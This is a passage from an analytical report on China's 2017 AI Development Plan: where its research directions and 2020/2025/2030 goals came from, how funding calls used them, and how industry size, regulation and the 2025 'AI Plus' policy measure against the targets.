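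In the Plan's section on defence, the State Council asks for AI to support command decisions, war games and military equipment, and for military and civilian researchers to share platforms and results. Pan's paper barely mentions the military. But one of the crowd intelligence survey's seven authors worked at the People's Liberation Army's National University of Defense Technology, so at least one person close to the project had a military connection.

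Pan's research agenda also left out talent policy. The Plan calls for AI colleges, more places for master's and doctoral students, degrees that combine AI with subjects such as law or biology, recruitment from abroad, and AI courses in primary and secondary schools.

### Law, ethics and safety

Pan quotes famous scientists' warnings that AI could end the human race, or overtake it within a century, but does not discuss them further or propose any rules. Judging by Pan's summaries, none of the eleven papers in the January 2017 special issue is about law or ethics. The academy members call for explainable, robust AI and for keeping people involved. These goals are relevant to safety, but they are about making systems work well, and the members do not say who should be responsible for the damage when a system fails.

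In the Plan's opening section, the State Council warns that AI may change employment, strain law and social ethics, violate privacy and challenge international norms. It then calls for development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so the Plan's headings on the subject cover both accidents and threats to the state.

Later in the Plan, the State Council calls for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing responsibility, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. It also wants to specify the 法律主体 of AI, the "legal subject" that holds rights and duties. DigiChina's translation, "the main body of AI", loses the legal meaning. The Chinese phrase leaves open whether the drafters meant only makers and users or also AI systems themselves. The Plan also mentions joint international research on "robot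 alienation", which probably means robots departing from what people intended.

The Plan describes two layers of supervision, holding designers accountable and monitoring how people use the product. Regulators would follow the whole process from the algorithm to its application. The Plan says near-term work on risk should concentrate on jobs and long-term work on social ethics. The State Council also wants tests for risk, uncertainty and explainability. The last platform in Box 3 is partly for testing the safety of algorithms. Testing is closer to the academy's technical interests than anything else in this part of the Plan.

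### How the ministry used the five directions

The ministry's draft of the 2018 funding call has 17 topics, grouped under theory, technology and chips. Five of the seven technology topics correspond to the first five entries of Box 2, in the same order. The other two cover perception, which is inserted into the sequence, and robot dexterity, which comes last. Crowd intelligence has two topics, a theoretical one on incentives and emergence and another on software development by a community of a million people.

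The topic on hybrid intelligence is about tasks marked by "uncertainty, vulnerability and openness" (不确定性、脆弱性和开放性), the same three nouns in the same order as in the abstract by Zheng and colleagues. The abstract's argument is about the limits of machines. The ministry adds a safety argument that closely coupling human judgement to the machine should prevent risky decisions and "loss of control" of the system.

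In its 2020 call, the Ministry of Science and Technology again named the "five directions" (五大方向) in its statement of aims, but it relied on them less than before to organise the work. The 22 tasks fall under theory, technology, sensing and chips, and applications. Many of them, such as translating between Chinese and other languages, marking exam papers and helping doctors, do not clearly belong to any one direction. No task is mainly about crowds of people on the internet. The call uses 群体智能 for groups of drones and household robots that work together, so the term had moved closer in meaning to "swarm", the translation some translators had chosen in 2017.

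Funding also went to safety, a topic in the Plan. One of the 22 tasks was to develop methods for proving that AI systems behave as intended and for defending them against malicious inputs. The proofs had to cover at least three common kinds of deep learning model with a million parameters or more.

### What shared wording can prove

The matching set of five and the phrases from the surveys make it very likely that the academy's work reached the people who wrote the research sections, but these matches don't show who those people were. Zheng or a colleague could have written the passage on hybrid intelligence, an official could have copied it from the published paper, or both texts could be based on an unpublished academy report. The matches also vary in strength. The phrase from Zheng and colleagues is in Chinese in both texts and differs by only one character. Pan's editorial is in English,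 so only its items and their order can be compared with Box 2.

The dates do not fully establish whether phrases passed from the surveys into the draft or from the draft into the surveys. The surveys came out after the academy had its commission, so the same people may have been working on a survey and a draft at once. The evidence is stronger for the five directions as a set, since Fudan's notice shows that nearly the same topics were there when the drafting group first met.

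The lack of overlap on law, social governance and defence is harder to interpret, because the academy's private reports to the government may have covered topics that its members left out of papers for other researchers.

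## What are the three-step goals to 2030, and where did they come from?

In the Plan, the State Council sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, which it calls "three steps" (三步走). The table summarises them from the Plan's Chinese text. The yuan figures are minimums.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing against the world | AI technology and applications keep pace with the advanced world level | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Theory, technology and applications reach a world-leading level overall; China is a main world centre of AI innovation |
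| Research | Important progress in all five of the academy's directions | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; AI that can learn autonomously | Major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and crowd intelligence |
| Industry size | Core: 150 billion yuan; related: 1 trillion | Core: 400 billion; related: 5 trillion | Core: 1 trillion; related: 10 trillion |
| Law and ethics | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | First system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety | More complete system of laws, norms and policies |

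The 2030 goal for China's standing in AI is more ambiguous than some translations suggest. DigiChina translates it as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Ding also interprets the last step as primacy. But Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "major" as well as "primary", so the phrase could describe one major centre among several. The government's English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), uses the weaker phrase "a global innovation center in this field".

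### How the research goals change

Only the 2020 goal follows the academy's scheme of five directions. For 2025, the State Council names none of the five and asks for AI with "autonomous learning ability", which elsewhere in the Plan falls mainly under advanced machine learning, a subject outside the academy's scheme. The 2030 list includes three of the five and adds brain-inspired intelligence, which is also outside the scheme.

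The drafters may have been sorting topics by how soon they expected results. The Plan's opening section calls the five directions the current focus of AI, while brain-inspired intelligence is still gathering strength (蓄势待发). It also says that China already leads the world in recognising speech and images. A drafter who believed this could have expected big data and cross-media intelligence to be largely finished by 2030. But no official gave this explanation, and different people may have written the lists.

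### The industry targets

Ding cites the market research firm iiMedia, which put the output of China's AI industry at 10 billion yuan in 2016. To reach 150 billion in 2020, the industry had to grow fifteenfold in four years, or about 97 percent a year. The next two steps require much slower growth, about 22 percent a year to reach 400 billion yuan in 2025 and about 20 percent a year to reach 1 trillion in 2030. The targets for related industries imply growth of about 38 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 15 percent after that.

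The State Council probably started from a larger figure than iiMedia's, a possibility that Ding also raises. If it had used iiMedia's figure, it would have been planning for an industry that nearly doubles every year until 2020 and then slows to a fifth of that pace, which would be strange.

The State Council does not define the "core" industry. Ding thinks the best guide is an older government plan, which separates core AI technologies, such as deep learning, chips and computer vision, from products such as smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots. Under that division, a company that makes self-driving cars is in a related industry. But the Plan's chapter on the economy suggests a different division. It lists "emerging AI industries", including robots, self-driving vehicles and smartphones, separately from older sectors that AI should upgrade, such as farming and logistics. If the first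 list is the core, the same carmaker is in the core industry.

The size of the related industries is even harder to measure. The Chinese phrase, 带动相关产业规模, refers to the size of the industries that AI "brings along", so a statistician has to decide how much of, say, the car industry's sales to credit to AI. It is also unclear what to measure, because 规模 just means "scale". Ding interprets it as gross output, which counts sales to other companies as well as to final users, while other English reports translate it as "market size". The government's English summary uses "total output value" and gives only the 1 trillion yuan figure, without mentioning core or related industries.

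The State Council asked for annual and mid-term assessments of the Plan. Because the Plan leaves so much undefined, the assessors' choice of definitions can greatly change the results.

### The "Internet Plus" plan

The older plan that Ding uses is the "Internet Plus" AI action plan, which four government agencies issued for the years to 2018. It came out in May 2016, about four months before the academy received its commission. According to CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, the agencies wanted China's technology and industry to reach "international parity" by 2018. They also wanted basic systems of standards and services, and a market for AI applications "at the 100-billion level". The Plan's 2020 step includes all of these goals, somewhat enlarged and set two years later.

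The Chinese text of the 2016 plan and the Plan's industry goal for 2020 share one identical phrase, 培育若干全球领先的人工智能骨干企业 (cultivating several world-leading backbone AI companies).

Some of the Plan's material on policing and consumer products also comes from the 2016 plan. The sentence about trying out AI-based public security in suitable neighbourhoods and cities is almost word for word the same, and so is part of the passage on smart homes.

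The 2016 plan may also explain the odd growth rates. If the drafters assumed a base of 100 billion yuan in 2018, the core target for 2020 requires growth of about 22 percent a year, about the same as the two later steps. They could have produced all three core targets by extending the 2018 figure at 20-odd percent a year and rounding. This is only a guess, because "100-billion level" is an order of magnitude, which Ding reads as "hundreds of billions", and a market for applications is not the same as a core industry. Still, 100 billion fits the targets better than iiMedia's 10 billion.

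### What the goals owe to the academy

The academy's September 2016 commission already specified 2030, a date that came from the ministry. The State Council tied the 2020 step to national goals it already had for that year, such as building a "moderately prosperous society". All three deadlines are also the final years of China's five-year plans, so officials in almost any ministry would have picked the same dates.

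The stages and industry targets do not come from Pan's writings either. His 2016 paper contains neither, and the goals in his 2018 editorial are the Plan's.

The AI megaproject, which grew out of the academy's proposal, has a two-step strategy. In a draft call for applications for 2020, the Ministry of Science and Technology describes the steps as 并跑 (running alongside the leaders) and then 领跑 (leading) in all five directions. The difference may suggest that the Plan's three steps did not come from the academy, but the ministry could have rewritten the megaproject's strategy after 2017 or condensed the Plan's three steps into two.

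Officials did not explain where the goals came from. In the Xinhua interview, Wang Zhigang described each of the three steps but left out all the yuan figures.

The academy's influence is therefore clearest in the research goal for 2020. The industry targets look more like the work of the four agencies behind the "Internet Plus" plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology was one of them, so it could have combined both sets of material without the academy's help. Nothing public suggests that the academy's unpublished reports had their own targets.

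### The industry in 2025 and 2026

On paper, China's core AI industry reached three times its 2025 target. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put its size at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, with over 6,200 companies, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That also exceeds the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan.

The latest official figure, from 2 December 2026, is also "more than 1.2 trillion" yuan. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quotes an official at the same ministry, who put the number of companies higher, at over 6,600. The total is probably the 2025 figure repeated rather than a sign that growth has stopped.

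China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) attributes the 1.2 trillion yuan estimate to a research institute under the industry ministry, which also found that the industry grew 40 percent in 2025. That implies about 860 billion yuan in 2024, so the industry had passed the 2025 target at least a year early. None of these announcements includes a figure for 2020, so they cannot show whether China met the first target on time.

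AI grew faster than most forecasters expected, but the 2025 figure for China's core industry may also include things that iiMedia left out. Starting from iiMedia's 10 billion yuan in 2016, the industry would have had to grow by about 70 percent a year for nine years to reach it. Ding also cites forecasts of the global AI market in 2025, the highest of which was 126 billion dollars. China's reported core industry alone came to about 174 billion dollars.

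Estimates of the industry's size vary widely with the definition of "core". Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, reports that the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body affiliated with the industry ministry, put the revenue of the "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, four times the minister's figure for the same year. Both figures exceed the 400 billion yuan target, so the industry probably met it, but by how much depends on which figure is right.

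The center also forecasts 12.6 trillion yuan for the core in 2030. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the state planning commission, expects AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan that year, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). His figure is the same as the Plan's 2017 target but smaller than the center's forecast for the core alone, so the two bodies can't be using the same categories.

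### Standing, law and safety

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes China's progress as uneven. By about 2020, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind in language models. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which the paper judges comparable to the best American models. R1 did not give China a lead, but Li Lecheng could also say that China ranked first in downloads of open-source models. This makes a reasonable case that China met the goal, which was only for "some" technologies to lead the world.

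It is less clear that China met the legal goals. Singer and Sheehan describe 2017 to early 2020 as a period of "minimal regulation". The plan called for first regulations "in some areas" by 2020, but the internet regulator's first major AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes, took effect in March 2022 and January 2023. In April 2023 the regulator published a draft on generative AI that required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was softer. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in March 2025.

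China also put off a planned comprehensive national AI law, and as of July 2025 it was still adding to its existing rules instead. The 2025 goal called for a first "system of laws", and 法律 ("laws") normally means statutes passed by the legislature, while the regulations above come from government agencies. If those regulations count, China had met this part of the goal in outline.

Whether China has met the goal on assessment depends on whether 安全 means security or safety. The regulator has a working system for checking chatbot output. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with it in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and its teams audit how models respond to politically sensitive questions. A standards body has drafted detailed security requirements.

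Work on dangers such as losing control of an AI system started later. In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and around the release of R1, sixteen companies made safety commitments similar to those foreign firms had made in Seoul. The China AI Safety and Development Association followed a few weeks later, and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. By mid-2025, China could assess AI systems for forbidden content much better than for catastrophic risk.

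### New steps under "AI Plus"

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which set three new steps, for 2027, 2030 and 2035. By 2027 the State Council wants AI deeply integrated into six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It also wants more than 70 percent of the country to be using AI agents and a new generation of "intelligent terminals", such as AI phones and connected cars, by then. That share should rise to over 90 percent by 2030, and by 2035 China should have entered a "new stage" of the intelligent economy and society.

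A month earlier, Singer and Sheehan had described AI Plus as more of a rallying cry than a plan, with no division of tasks among ministries. The August policy set dates and percentage targets for it, and ministries have since added their own. In January 2026, eight government departments issued a plan for AI in manufacturing that aims to secure the supply of key AI technologies by 2027, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026).

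The main change from 2017 is that the government's targets now cover how many people and organisations use AI, rather than how much the AI industry produces. Usage is closer to what the government wants from the technology, but it has the same problem with definitions. Companies shipped over 100 million intelligent terminals, including AI-powered phones and computers, in the first half of 2026, so China could get a good part of the way to 70 percent just by people replacing their old phones.
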